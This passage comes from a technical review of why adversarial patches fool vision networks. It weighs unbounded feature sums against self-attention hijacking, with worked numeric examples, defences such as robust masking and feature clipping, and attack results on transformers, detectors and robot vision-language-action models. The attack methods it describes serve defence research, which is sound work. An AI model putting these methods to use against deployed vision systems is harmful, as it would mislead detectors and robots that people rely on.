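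The two papers differ less in their numbers than in their descriptions, in which one says that a patch reaches most cells and the other that its effect stays near the patch. A bound of 2.2 means that the patch's total influence is about 16 times its influence on the most affected cell. In the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, patches increased the number of cells with wrong predictions by a similar amount, 12 to 20, although these patches were smaller and made for single pictures. They also note that a patch has little influence on a cell when it is far from the centre of that cell's receptive field. So it is more accurate to say that a patch strongly affects about a third of ResNet-50's grid than that it controls most of it.

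Controlling a third of the grid still helps the attacker a great deal. Suppose the true class leads a rival by 1 in every cell that the patch doesn't affect. An attacker who controls 16 of the 49 cells has to give the rival an average lead of just over 2 in them, because the true class's leads in the other 33 cells add up to 33. An attacker who controls only two cells would need an average lead of about 24. Averaging permits either attack, but the first should be much easier.

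### The most cells a patch can affect

If a network's receptive fields are small, one can calculate the largest number of cells that a patch can affect. In a single row of pixels, each cell depends on $r$ neighbouring pixels, and the fields of adjacent cells start $s$ pixels apart (the stride). The patch covers $p$ pixels, starting at pixel $b$.

A field that starts at pixel $a$ overlaps the patch if it starts no later than the patch's last pixel ($a \le b+p-1$) and ends no earlier than the patch's first pixel ($a+r-1 \ge b$). So $a$ must lie between $b-r+1$ and $b+p-1$, a range of $p+r-1$ pixels. Fields start only at every $s$-th pixel, so the number of affected cells per side is at most

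$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Xiang and colleagues applied this formula to BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge built to classify pictures from small squares. With 17-pixel squares and a stride of 8, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most $(32+17-1)/8 = 6$ cells per side, or 36 in all. The patch covers 2% of a 224-pixel picture, and the 36 cells are 5% of the BagNet's 26 by 26 grid. With 33-pixel squares, the limit rises to 8 cells per side, or 64 in all. For ResNet-50, which has a receptive field of 483 pixels and a stride of 32, the formula gives 17 cells per side, but the grid has only 7 per side, so the formula sets no limit.

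### When it helps to use more of the object

Limiting the number of affected cells isn't enough to protect a network, even one that uses a lot of the object. Suppose two networks each have total evidence of 200 for the class "cow". In the first, the evidence comes from 10 cells with a value of 20 each, and in the second, from 40 cells with a value of 5 each. A patch covers 6 of these cells, removes their evidence for "cow", and gives "soccer ball" a value of 100 in each.

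| | "Cow", concentrated | "Cow", spread | "Soccer ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 80 | 170 | 600 |
| Every cell capped at 10 | 40 | 170 | 60 |

Without a cap, the patch's 600 for soccer ball easily beats the evidence for cow in both networks. The second network keeps 170 for cow, more than twice the first network's 80, as the narrow-reliance view would predict, but both are far below 600. With a cap of 10, the patch's total falls to 60, which still beats the first network's concentrated evidence but loses to the second network's spread evidence.

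No other cap would protect the first network from this patch. If the cap is 20 or less, the cow's four remaining cells supply at most four times the cap, while the patch supplies six times the cap. If the cap is higher, the cow's cells still supply only 80, while the patch supplies more than 120. The second network is safe with any cap up to 28.

The result is different when the patch lies beside the cow. Without a cap, the patch's 600 exceeds the cow's 200 in both networks. With a cap of 10, the patch's 60 is less than the cow's total in either network, since the first has 100 left and the second has all 200. So in this example, how much of the object a network uses matters only when injected evidence is limited, and then mainly for patches that cover the cells the network relies on.

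### Clipping and masking

The simplest way to limit injected evidence is to clip the values in each cell. A defence called Clipped BagNet replaces each value $u$ with $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. This turns 20 into 0, 60 into 0.96 and 100 into 0.999, so an attacker gains almost nothing by raising a value from 60 to 100. A patch can put the true class at most 2 behind another class in each cell it affects. If it can affect $k$ cells, the defence certifies a picture when the true class leads by more than $2k$ in the other cells, so 36 affected cells require a lead of more than 72.

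Xiang and colleagues proposed robust masking, which deletes suspicious values instead. For each class, the defence sets negative values to zero and finds the window of $w$ by $w$ cells with the highest total. It then deletes that window and adds up the remaining values. The predicted label is the class with the highest remaining total.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose that a wrong class has a total of $e$ inside the window that the patch can affect and $t$ outside it. The attacker controls $e$ but not $t$. The defence deletes the window with the highest total, $e'$, so $e' \ge e$, and the remaining score is

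$$t + e - e' \le t.$$

The attacker therefore can't raise any wrong class above the evidence that class already has in the rest of the picture. The defence deletes large injected values, and small ones do little harm.

The true class may lose evidence twice, because the patch can remove one window and the defence then masks the strongest remaining window. The defence certifies a picture if the true class would still beat every wrong class after both losses, wherever the patch is placed. In the cow example, suppose a window can hold six of the cow's cells. The network with 10 strong cells can lose all of them, six to the patch and four to the mask, while the network with 40 weak cells loses at most 60 of its 200 units of evidence.

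The table shows the results on ImageNet. The voting defence, De-randomized Smoothing, counts at most one vote from each strip of the picture.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Votes from strips | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| BagNet with robust masking | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

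On the ten classes of ImageNette, robust masking certified 86.7% of the pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. When Xiang and colleagues ran the same BagNet without masking, it labelled 95.5% of the unattacked pictures correctly, but they could not certify any of them. Small receptive fields alone do not guarantee robustness, because an attacker can still use the patch to put any value into the 36 cells it affects.

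Another of their tests measures how much damage a patch could do by hiding evidence alone. They deleted a 6 by 6 window from the BagNet's grid, for all classes at once, and tried every position. The network got 4.1% of ImageNette pictures wrong with nothing deleted, and 7.3% wrong for at least one position of the window. So removing everything a 2% patch can reach would change the result for only about 3% of the pictures. This strongly suggests that a patch does most of its damage by injecting evidence, at least in this network.

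### Training without the strongest region

Robust masking succeeds partly because of how Xiang and colleagues trained the BagNet. After ordinary training, they trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the training pictures) while masking the window with the most evidence for the true class. This raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, and from 31.7% to 47.3% on CIFAR-10 against a slightly larger patch. Accuracy without an attack did not fall on any of the datasets.

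This is the closest their experiments come to the cow example. With masking, a network that can still classify an image correctly without its strongest region is much easier to certify. On ImageNet, the training accounts for about 13 of the 19 points by which robust masking beats Clipped BagNet. The rest comes from the masking and a different way of clipping.

The training imitates the calculation that decides whether a picture gets a certificate, so we would expect some improvement. Still, the improvement suggests that narrow reliance matters in real networks once something limits the evidence a patch can add. It doesn't show that the network came to use more of the animal, because the extra evidence could lie in the background.

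### Distant patches in object detectors

The spread of a patch's influence is hard to separate from the effect of averaging in an ordinary classifier, but easier in an object detector, which draws a labeled box around each object. The detector YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes for each cell without averaging over the grid. To hide a distant object, a patch in the corner must therefore influence the cells that detect that object, rather than just create huge values in its own cells.

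In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues showed that a patch can make a detector miss objects the patch doesn't touch. For each of 20 classes, they trained one patch to make YOLOv2 miss objects of that class. They put the patch in the top left corner, where it covered just under 6% of the picture, and used only pictures in which no object of that class touched it. Mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects and draws few false boxes, fell from 76.9% to 56.2% on new pictures. They ignored false boxes on the patch itself, so the fall comes mainly from missed objects. In a similar test, a plain white patch and a patch of random noise did no harm.

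They then replaced the filters in the later layers with filters one cell wide, which can't combine neighbouring cells. The patch now had no effect: precision was 59.6% with or without it. This is strong evidence that the attack depended on wide receptive fields. But the change also lowered precision on unattacked pictures by 17 points, so the detector had been benefiting from the same context.

Saha and colleagues kept most of that benefit with a gentler method, training YOLOv2 with a penalty on any influence from outside an object's box. Precision was 76.1% without a patch and 64.8% with one, so the patch did a little over half as much damage as before. Training on pictures with objects pasted into unrelated scenes reduced the damage further, to about 5 points, but lowered precision without a patch to 65.7%.

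Distance does protect an object when receptive fields are small. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) combines an ordinary detector with a clipped BagNet that checks for missed objects. The system certifies an object if, whatever the patch contains, it will detect at least part of the object or raise an alarm. On PASCAL VOC, assuming an otherwise perfect detector, it certified 28.6% of objects against distant patches, 20.7% against nearby ones and 8.3% against patches on the object. These figures are low partly because many of the objects are small. Classes with larger objects had higher rates, reaching about 60% for dogs against nearby patches. This fits the cow example, in which more evidence helps when the injected values are limited, although dogs differ from other classes in more than size.

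### Distant changes in segmentation networks

Segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture, can also make errors far from the pixels that an attacker changes. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, attacked five such networks on street scenes 1,024 pixels wide. They tried to make the networks label vehicles as background by changing only pixels of the static background, such as roads and buildings, at least a set distance from any moving object. The table gives the share of target pixels that received the attacker's label.

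| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped at 90%, so the first column may understate the differences. FCN uses the least context of the five networks. PSPNet adds averages over large parts of the picture, and PSANet and DANet combine the features of each position with those of all the others. These three are built on the same ResNet as FCN, so the ResNet's own receptive field can't explain why distant changes affected them so much more. The extra steps that combine distant features are the likelier cause. This agrees with the finding that a cell's effective receptive field is much smaller than its full one.

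In these attacks, the attacker could change pixels only by a limited amount but over a large area of background, so they were not patch attacks as defined here. Nakka and Salzmann also tried a single patch in the centre of the picture, again with limited changes, and trained it to work on new scenes. The patch covered 2.3% of the picture and changed the labels of 60% of the pixels in PSANet, 11% in PSPNet and 4% in FCN. A small patch can therefore have a very wide effect in some networks that use a lot of context, but not in all of them.

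### The price of small receptive fields

The main practical objection to small receptive fields is that they reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of pictures correctly, the BagNet with 17-pixel squares 56.5%, and the same BagNet with robust masking about 54.6%. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from shrinking the fields rather than from robust masking, which limits the sum. The loss is smaller with fewer classes. When the task was to distinguish cats from dogs, accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 97.5%, and Xiang and colleagues certified 91.4% of the pictures against a 2% patch.

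Shrinking the receptive fields can also concentrate the evidence in fewer cells. When Xiang and colleagues capped every cell's value at 5 on ImageNette, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. The BagNet with 17-pixel squares fell from 95.9% to 87.9%, and one with 9-pixel squares fell from 92.5% to 73.8%. They explain that small squares often contain too little information to classify, so the few cells that do identify the object need large values to determine the label. Limiting how far a patch's influence spreads may therefore make it harder to limit the values as well without losing accuracy.

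Smaller fields also do not always give better protection. On ImageNette, certified accuracy against a 3% patch was 82.1% with 33-pixel fields, 83.0% with 17-pixel fields and 79.8% with 9-pixel fields. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 6.2% of the picture, the corresponding figures were 20.6%, 26.8% and 37.5%. Smaller fields helped there, but some of the gain may come from the method of proof rather than the network, because the proof treats every cell the patch touches as fully controlled by the attacker, and larger fields produce more cells that the patch touches but barely changes.

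### Limiting the values in ordinary networks

If large receptive fields were the main cause, it should be hard to protect a network that keeps them. Yu and colleagues did so by limiting the features. Their method, feature norm clipping, shortens any cell's list of features whose norm is more than $\alpha$ times the average for the grid. With $f_{ij}$ for the features of one cell and $\overline{\lVert f\rVert}$ for the average norm, the clipped features are

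$$g_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\lVert f_{ij}\rVert}\,\min\left(\lVert f_{ij}\rVert,\ \alpha\,\overline{\lVert f\rVert}\right).$$

They inserted this step throughout standard networks that others had trained, without changing the filters. With $\alpha = 1.1$, no cell's norm can exceed the average by more than 10%.

Clipping raised ResNet-50's accuracy under a universal patch covering 5% of the picture from 0.3% to 59.6%, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 76.1% to 73.3%. The attacker knew about the clipping and optimised the patch against the clipped network. The results for Inception v3 were similar. The accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, rose from 4.7% to 49.5% under the patch but fell by six points on clean pictures.

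This is the best evidence that unlimited values matter more than wide receptive fields, because clipping removed most of the damage while the filters and the full receptive fields stayed the same. However, the clipping shrinks the features at the patch in every block of layers, so it weakens the patch's influence on later layers as well as on the final sum. The experiment therefore doesn't completely separate the effect of summing from the effect of spreading.

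The 59.6% was also measured against particular attacks and isn't guaranteed to hold against others. When Yu and colleagues made a separate patch for each picture, using $\alpha = 1.0$, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.6%. A better attack might lower it further. They report that their method does much better on ResNet-50 than robust masking, which kept 33.8% of pictures correctly classified under the same kind of attack. But Xiang and colleagues designed robust masking for networks with small receptive fields, and it loses its guarantee on ResNet-50.

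*PatchCleanser* doesn't need small receptive fields either, because it masks the image instead of the features, and a patch that has been masked out can't influence any feature. Small receptive fields are therefore only one way to stop a patch from deciding the label.

One could also test the cow example directly by running patch attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CutMix, each with and without feature norm clipping. If the example is right, any extra use of the object that CutMix teaches should help the network resist the attacks much more with clipping than without it. Yu and colleagues describe one failure that gives some support to this. In a picture of chocolate sauce, clipping reduced the features at the patch, but the network still gave the attacker's label. They think the sauce had too little visible texture to produce strong features.

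## The view that self-attention is the cause

In a convolutional network that averages its last grid, every cell has the same fixed share of the score. A transformer calculates these shares from the picture, so a patch may be able to raise its own share and lower the object's. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence for transformers, calls this an "attention hijack".

If self-attention makes classifiers vulnerable to patch attacks, using more of the object wouldn't help much. A network could find evidence for "cow" all over the animal, and the patch could still keep that evidence from affecting the label.

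### How a token gets its weight

For each token, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To find how much weight token $i$ gives to token $j$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. It divides the result by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values:

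$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

In a made-up example, a picture has three tokens, which show a cow's muzzle, its flank and some grass. The lists have $d = 4$ entries, so $\sqrt{d} = 2$.

| Token | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 1) |
| Flank | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 1) |
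| Grass | (2, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The muzzle's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys. Halving them gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The muzzle token therefore takes most of its new content from itself and very little from the grass.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on the grass that changes the first entry of the grass's key from 0 to 5. Every query has a 2 in that position, so every score for the grass rises by 5.

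| Weight given to the grass by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 9% | 94% |
| Flank | 9% | 94% |
| Grass | 33% | 99% |

The softmax is exponential, so each extra point on the grass's score multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. If the values hold 10, 2 and 0 units of evidence for "cow", the muzzle token's output falls from 7.1 to 0.5. The patch causes this drop by reducing the weight on the evidence for "cow", without covering any part of the cow or adding evidence for another class.

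Real transformers have some protection against this. They add the output to what the token already contained, so the muzzle token keeps its own features. Each layer also runs several copies of the calculation, called attention heads, with different learned weights, and a patch may capture only some of the heads.

### Drawing every query to one key

The attack in the example works because all three queries point partly in the same direction. If their first entries were 2, −2 and 0, the same change to the key would raise the muzzle's score for the grass by 5, lower the flank's by 5 and leave the grass's own score unchanged. The weights on the grass would then be 94%, less than 0.1% and 33%, so only the muzzle would attend mostly to the patch.

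In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) studied when a single key can attract nearly all queries. They generated random tokens whose entries had mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and set each query to $-w$ times its token and each key to $w$ times its token. In every entry, the queries then centre on $-w\mu$ and the keys on $w\mu$, a gap of $2w|\mu|$, while both groups have a standard deviation of $w$. When $\mu$ is zero, queries and keys are mixed together, and a key that moves towards some queries moves away from others. When $\mu$ is large, they form two separate clusters, and a key that moves towards the query cluster gets closer to all the queries.

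They let an attacker change one token by at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry, and looked for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that made at least 95% of the queries give that token 99% of their attention weight. The attacker needed smaller changes when the inputs were further from zero on average. Larger model weights and tokens with more entries also helped the attacker, because they amplify small changes.

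Trained transformers often meet these conditions. The step that normalises tokens before self-attention usually includes a learned shift, so the tokens aren't centred on zero. Training also makes the weights larger. In the first layer of a base-size vision transformer (ViT), the product of the query and key matrices could stretch an input by at most a factor of 0.8 before training and 61 after. In DeiT, a transformer of the same design with a different training recipe, the factor was 175. Some later layers had much smaller factors, such as about 5 in the sixth layer of the ViT.

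Ordinary patch attacks may only partly exploit this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so an attack that follows the gradient mostly changes the values. They therefore added a term to the attack's objective that rewards large dot products between the patch's key and the queries, in particular the class token's query. They placed a 16 by 16 pixel patch, which covers 0.5% of the picture and exactly one token, in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the share of these pictures that each network still labelled correctly.

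| Network | No attack | Ordinary attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT, tiny | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT, base | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT, tiny | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT, base | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

All four transformers did far worse than ResNet-50, but the attention term contributed little. On the base ViT, the ordinary attack alone removed 82 of the 85 points. The term made more difference with a weaker optimiser, lowering accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. These results don't show that attention was what failed, but they don't rule it out either, because an ordinary attack can also redirect attention without aiming to.

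The same researchers got clearer evidence from DETR, an object detector in which a ResNet passes its features to a transformer. They put a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture near the top left corner and ignored any boxes that lay mostly on the patch. On the version with a 101-layer ResNet, the ordinary attack lowered mean average precision from 54.4% to 31.8%, and adding the attention term lowered it to 2.1%. They then optimised the patch only to draw the queries in the transformer's first layer to a single token, and precision again fell to 2.1%. This attack did not use the detector's output, so misdirecting attention can be enough to make a network miss most objects.

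The attack worked less well on the version of DETR with a 50-layer ResNet, where precision fell from 53.0% to 29.5%. With a smaller patch, it did no better on this version than the ordinary attack. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that DETR is especially fragile where the ResNet passes its output to the transformer, because that output contains very large values. If so, the attack also depends partly on features whose values have no upper limit, which make ordinary convolutional networks vulnerable too.

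### Transformers and ResNets with the same training

Comparing a transformer with a ResNet can mislead if the two were trained differently. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin therefore trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. They divided each picture into 196 squares, one per token, and damaged some of them with either natural corruption, such as noise or blur, or an optimised patch. The table gives the share of each network's correctly classified pictures that it got wrong after the damage.

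| Damage | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 96 squares corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 squares corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 adversarial square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial squares | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-small resisted corruption better than ResNet-50 but was much easier to fool with a patch. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to self-attention, which lets a transformer give little weight to squares of the image that contain only noise (transformers also cope well with missing squares). But an attacker can design a square that receives a lot of weight.

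Their gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affected the score of the true class during an attack, support this only in part. In DeiT-small, the patch accounted for 2.0% of the map's total, compared with 0.4% in ResNet-50. The DeiT-small figure is about four times the patch's share of the picture, but the other 98% of the total lay outside the patch. Gradient maps don't measure attention weights, so the patch may have received a larger share of the attention than 2.0%. Still, the result looks very different from the three-token example, in which the patch dominates almost completely.

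Gu and colleagues also tested other designs, and these results are more convincing. MLP-Mixer cuts the picture into squares like a ViT but has no self-attention, and one adversarial square fooled it on 31.4% of pictures, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin Transformers use self-attention only among tokens in the same part of the picture, and they were about as robust as convolutional networks. So ViTs' extra weakness seems to come from self-attention across the whole picture, rather than from cutting the picture into squares or from self-attention in general.

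Work on detectors supports the same conclusion. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), patch attacks on image-wide dot-product attention don't transfer to deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few sampled positions. Deformable attention is still vulnerable to another attack, which uses one patch to redirect the sampling towards a second patch.

As a defence, Gu and colleagues propose dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

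$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}/T}}.$$

Raising the temperature makes the attention weights more equal. At the temperatures tested, up to 1.3, it made DeiT harder to fool and rarely reduced its ordinary accuracy. But it sets no upper limit on a token's weight. In the three-token example, a temperature of 1.3 lowers the muzzle's weight on the patched grass from 94% to 87%, and the attacker can restore it to 94% by raising the score from 5 to 6.

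### Adding attention to a detector

Comparing whole designs leaves many differences uncontrolled. A better test is to add self-attention to a network and change as little else as possible. Huang, Wang and colleagues did this in *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block* (2020), using Faster R-CNN, a detector built on a 101-layer ResNet. They trained one version as usual and another with a non-local block between two of the ResNet's later stages.

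A non-local block is a close relative of self-attention. With $x_m$ for the features of cell $m$, $g$ for a learned transformation and $W_z$ for a learned matrix, it calculates

$$y_k = \sum_m a_{km}\, g(x_m), \qquad z_k = W_z\, y_k + x_k.$$

In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the weights $a_{km}$ come from a softmax over dot products, as in a transformer.

The researchers optimised separate patches for the ordinary detector and the detector with the non-local block, and tested them on 4,073 pictures from car videos. Each patch was one and a half times as wide and as high as a stop sign, and was placed below the sign without touching it. Among pictures where a detector had found a sign before the attack, the patch made the ordinary detector miss it in 7.6% and the detector with the block miss it in 52.7%. The researchers also tried to make the detectors report a boat somewhere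 away from the patch. This never worked on the ordinary detector, but it worked on the detector with the block in 53.5% of pictures. Without an attack, the block slightly improved detection of stop signs, from 78.6% to 80.6%.

The attack also worked with printed patches filmed outdoors, which reduced the stop sign detection rate of the version with the block from about 90% to 48%. Huang and colleagues didn't run this test on the ordinary detector, so the result shows only that the threat isn't limited to digital images.

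When the researchers moved the patch around the picture, it succeeded against the detector with the block in more than 30% of cases at most positions, but it worked well against the ordinary detector only close to the sign. This is strong evidence that the block lets a patch affect distant objects.

It is less clear that the softmax weights were responsible. To explain the result, Huang and colleagues analysed a simpler block, with a single feature per cell and no softmax. With $N$ for the number of cells and $W_g$ for a learned weight, its output for cell $i$ is $y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_i x_j W_g x_j$, so for any other cell $m$

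$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_m} = \frac{2}{N}\, W_g\, x_i x_m.$$

This is non-zero whenever the features and $W_g$ are, however far apart the two cells are. The block therefore lets every cell influence every other cell, but so would a plain average over the whole grid. PSPNet, which uses such averages, was also vulnerable to distant changes in Nakka and Salzmann's attacks on street scenes. The block may help the attacker mainly by spreading the patch's influence, rather than by letting the patch reduce the weight of other cells. Training a third detector whose block gives every cell the same weight could separate these effects.

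### Stronger attacks on both kinds of network

In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) found that a network without self-attention is also vulnerable to patch attacks, which is evidence against self-attention being the root cause. They used a 16 by 16 pixel patch, the same size as in the previous experiments on classifiers, but let the attacker choose its position. For each of 1,000 pictures, they briefly optimised a patch at each of 365 positions, then continued optimising at the most promising fifth. The table gives the share of pictures that each network still labelled correctly.

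| Training | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | XCiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial | 14.5% | 21.4% | 18.7% |

After ordinary training, ResNet-50 misclassified almost every attacked picture, although it has no self-attention. XCiT, a related design that combines convolutions with a different form of attention, did slightly better, so transformer-like networks aren't always the weakest. But all three results are so close to zero that it would be unwise to rank the networks by them.

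Adversarial training with small changes to the whole picture also made all three networks more robust to patches. DeiT-S then did best and ResNet-50 worst, the reverse of what Gu and colleagues found after ordinary training. In the ordinary DeiT-S, the maps of the different attention heads were mostly sparse and similar to each other, while in the adversarially trained one they covered different parts of the object. So a transformer can keep its self-attention and draw on several parts of an animal, though attention maps alone don't show how much the label depends on each part.

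Much of the apparent advantage of ResNets over transformers comes from where researchers put the patch. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved theirs from the corner to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the transformers' results hardly changed. A ResNet therefore offers little extra protection against an attacker who can choose the patch's position.

Weak attacks can also make a transformer look safer than it is. Croce and Hein attacked the base-size DeiT with a patch in the same fixed corner that Lovisotto and colleagues had used, and lowered its accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0%.

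A patch's alignment with the tokens has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues mostly placed their patches exactly over one token, and when they placed them at random, the success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. When they moved a finished patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-small on 0.3% of pictures, compared with 8.4% when they moved it by the full width of a token. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes this as a serious obstacle to using such patches in the real world, where nobody can control how a camera's picture lines up with the tokens. But an attacker can plan for misalignment. Croce and Hein optimised patches that covered a quarter of each of four neighbouring tokens, and these also reduced DeiT-small's accuracy to 0%.

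Training may matter more than self-attention. Croce and Hein cite earlier work in which DeiTs and ResNets with similar training were similarly robust to patches, which conflicts with the matched comparison by Gu and colleagues. Robustness also varies widely among transformers. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapted patch attacks designed for convolutional networks to four transformers that classified pictures by whether they contained a person. The success rate was 40.0% on a ViT pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, 66.4% on another ViT, 65.2% on DINOv3 and 99.97% on the original DINO. All four have self-attention, so it can't explain the differences. Cools and colleagues attribute them largely to the amount and method of pre-training.

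Self-attention therefore gives a patch an extra way to change the label, and the experiments with DETR suggest that this can be enough on its own. But ResNet-50, which has no self-attention, also fails almost completely under patch attacks, because nothing limits how much a patch can add to the average of its features. A patch could still change the label in this second way if self-attention were removed.

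### Tokens that attract attention without an attack

Large attention weights on a single token aren't unusual, even in ordinary pictures. Researchers call tokens that attract much of the attention "attention sinks". Darcet and colleagues found such peaks on plain walls and sky, and Jiang and colleagues traced these peaks to particular neurons.

Sinks are also hard to remove. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that masking the original sinks causes other tokens to become sinks in DINOv2 and in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), concludes that registers, which are extra blank tokens, only move the sink to a place where it does less harm.

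Transformers with attention sinks classify ordinary pictures well, so attracting attention can't be harmful in itself. In the three-token example, the damage depends on what the tokens that attend to the patch lose and on what the patch's value vector contains. If the patched grass token has a value vector of zero and the muzzle token keeps its own features, later layers may still recover the evidence for "cow". An attack must also stop that evidence from reaching the class token, or provide stronger evidence for another class.

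Attackers may nevertheless exploit the mechanism behind sinks. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that adversarial attacks take advantage of massive activations, the extremely large feature values associated with sinks. The paper's defence adds a few secret tokens to the model. After training, these tokens restore the massive activations. But the defence also helped smaller models that don't have massive activations, so these activations can't be the whole explanation. The improvement applies to attackers who don't know the tokens, and the paper warns that an attacker might be able to train similar ones.

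### Patches in vision-language models

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a patch attack to models that combine pictures with language. The attack uses only the model's written answers. It masks each square of a picture to see how much the answer changes, then alters the most sensitive squares until the answer is wrong. An attacker therefore doesn't need to see the attention weights, but such an attack can't show whether attention was responsible for the wrong answer.

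More evidence about attention comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), researchers put a patch in the corner of the camera picture and mapped the attention from the instruction's words to each part of the picture. In the model OpenVLA, most of this attention went to the patch, and much less went to the robot arm and the relevant objects. The maps for a patch of random noise didn't show this shift. The attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) explicitly aims for the shift by rewarding a patch for drawing extra attention from the words that matter most for the robot's action.

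These maps show that attention shifts, but the shift could accompany the failure without causing it. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) made a patch without targeting attention. The model they attacked, π0, turns random noise into a robot movement in ten steps, and they optimised the patch to disturb only the first. The patch covered about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera and made the model fail on 99.8% of the simulated tasks it could otherwise do. An earlier benchmark had rated this type of model as notably robust, which Tae and Lee attribute to attacks that ignored how the model produces movements. As with DeiT, a stronger attack removed most of the apparent robustness.

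The most direct test of attention weights in a classifier uses written words instead of optimised patches. When the name of another class is written on a picture, CLIP often predicts that class. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the class token's attention went to such text in each attention head. The share was far higher in a few heads, all in the second half of the network, than in the rest. A simple classifier could reliably identify the written word from the class token only after these heads.

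Hufe and colleagues then changed the attention weights in these heads without changing the picture. They set the class token's weight on itself to a value $\alpha$ and scaled its weights on the picture to add up to $1-\alpha$. The higher $\alpha$ was, the less the written word affected the label. This shows that attention carries information about the misleading word to the label. It also shows that a sink can protect a network, since the class token takes in less of the text when it attends more to itself.

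On pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, switching off these heads' contributions to the class token raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points when the pictures had misleading text, and lowered it by less than 1 point when they didn't. On other datasets, the gains reached 31 points and the largest loss was 1.7 points. These heads made up at most about a tenth of all the heads. In this case, self-attention explains how a written word affects the label, but not why the word counts as evidence for an object. Hufe and colleagues attribute that to CLIP's training on captions.

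The defence works only against attacks that those heads respond to. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which switches off a similar set of heads, found that they respond to scrambled letters much as they do to real words, so they seem to detect the look of writing rather than its meaning. An attacker might get around the defence with handwriting or heavily distorted text, which the paper didn't test. Switching off the heads also makes the model worse at reading real signs, but the paper leaves measuring this effect to later work.

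## Whether the region a classifier relies on is the best place for a patch

Putting a patch on the decisive region, such as a cow's head, should help an attacker a lot if the patch works mainly by hiding evidence for the true label. If it works mainly by adding evidence for another class, the head should be only slightly better than the grass beside the cow. Good placement should therefore matter a lot if networks are vulnerable because they rely on too little of the object. It should matter little if they are vulnerable because nothing limits how much a patch adds to the sum, or because of self-attention, since a token can attract attention from anywhere in the picture.

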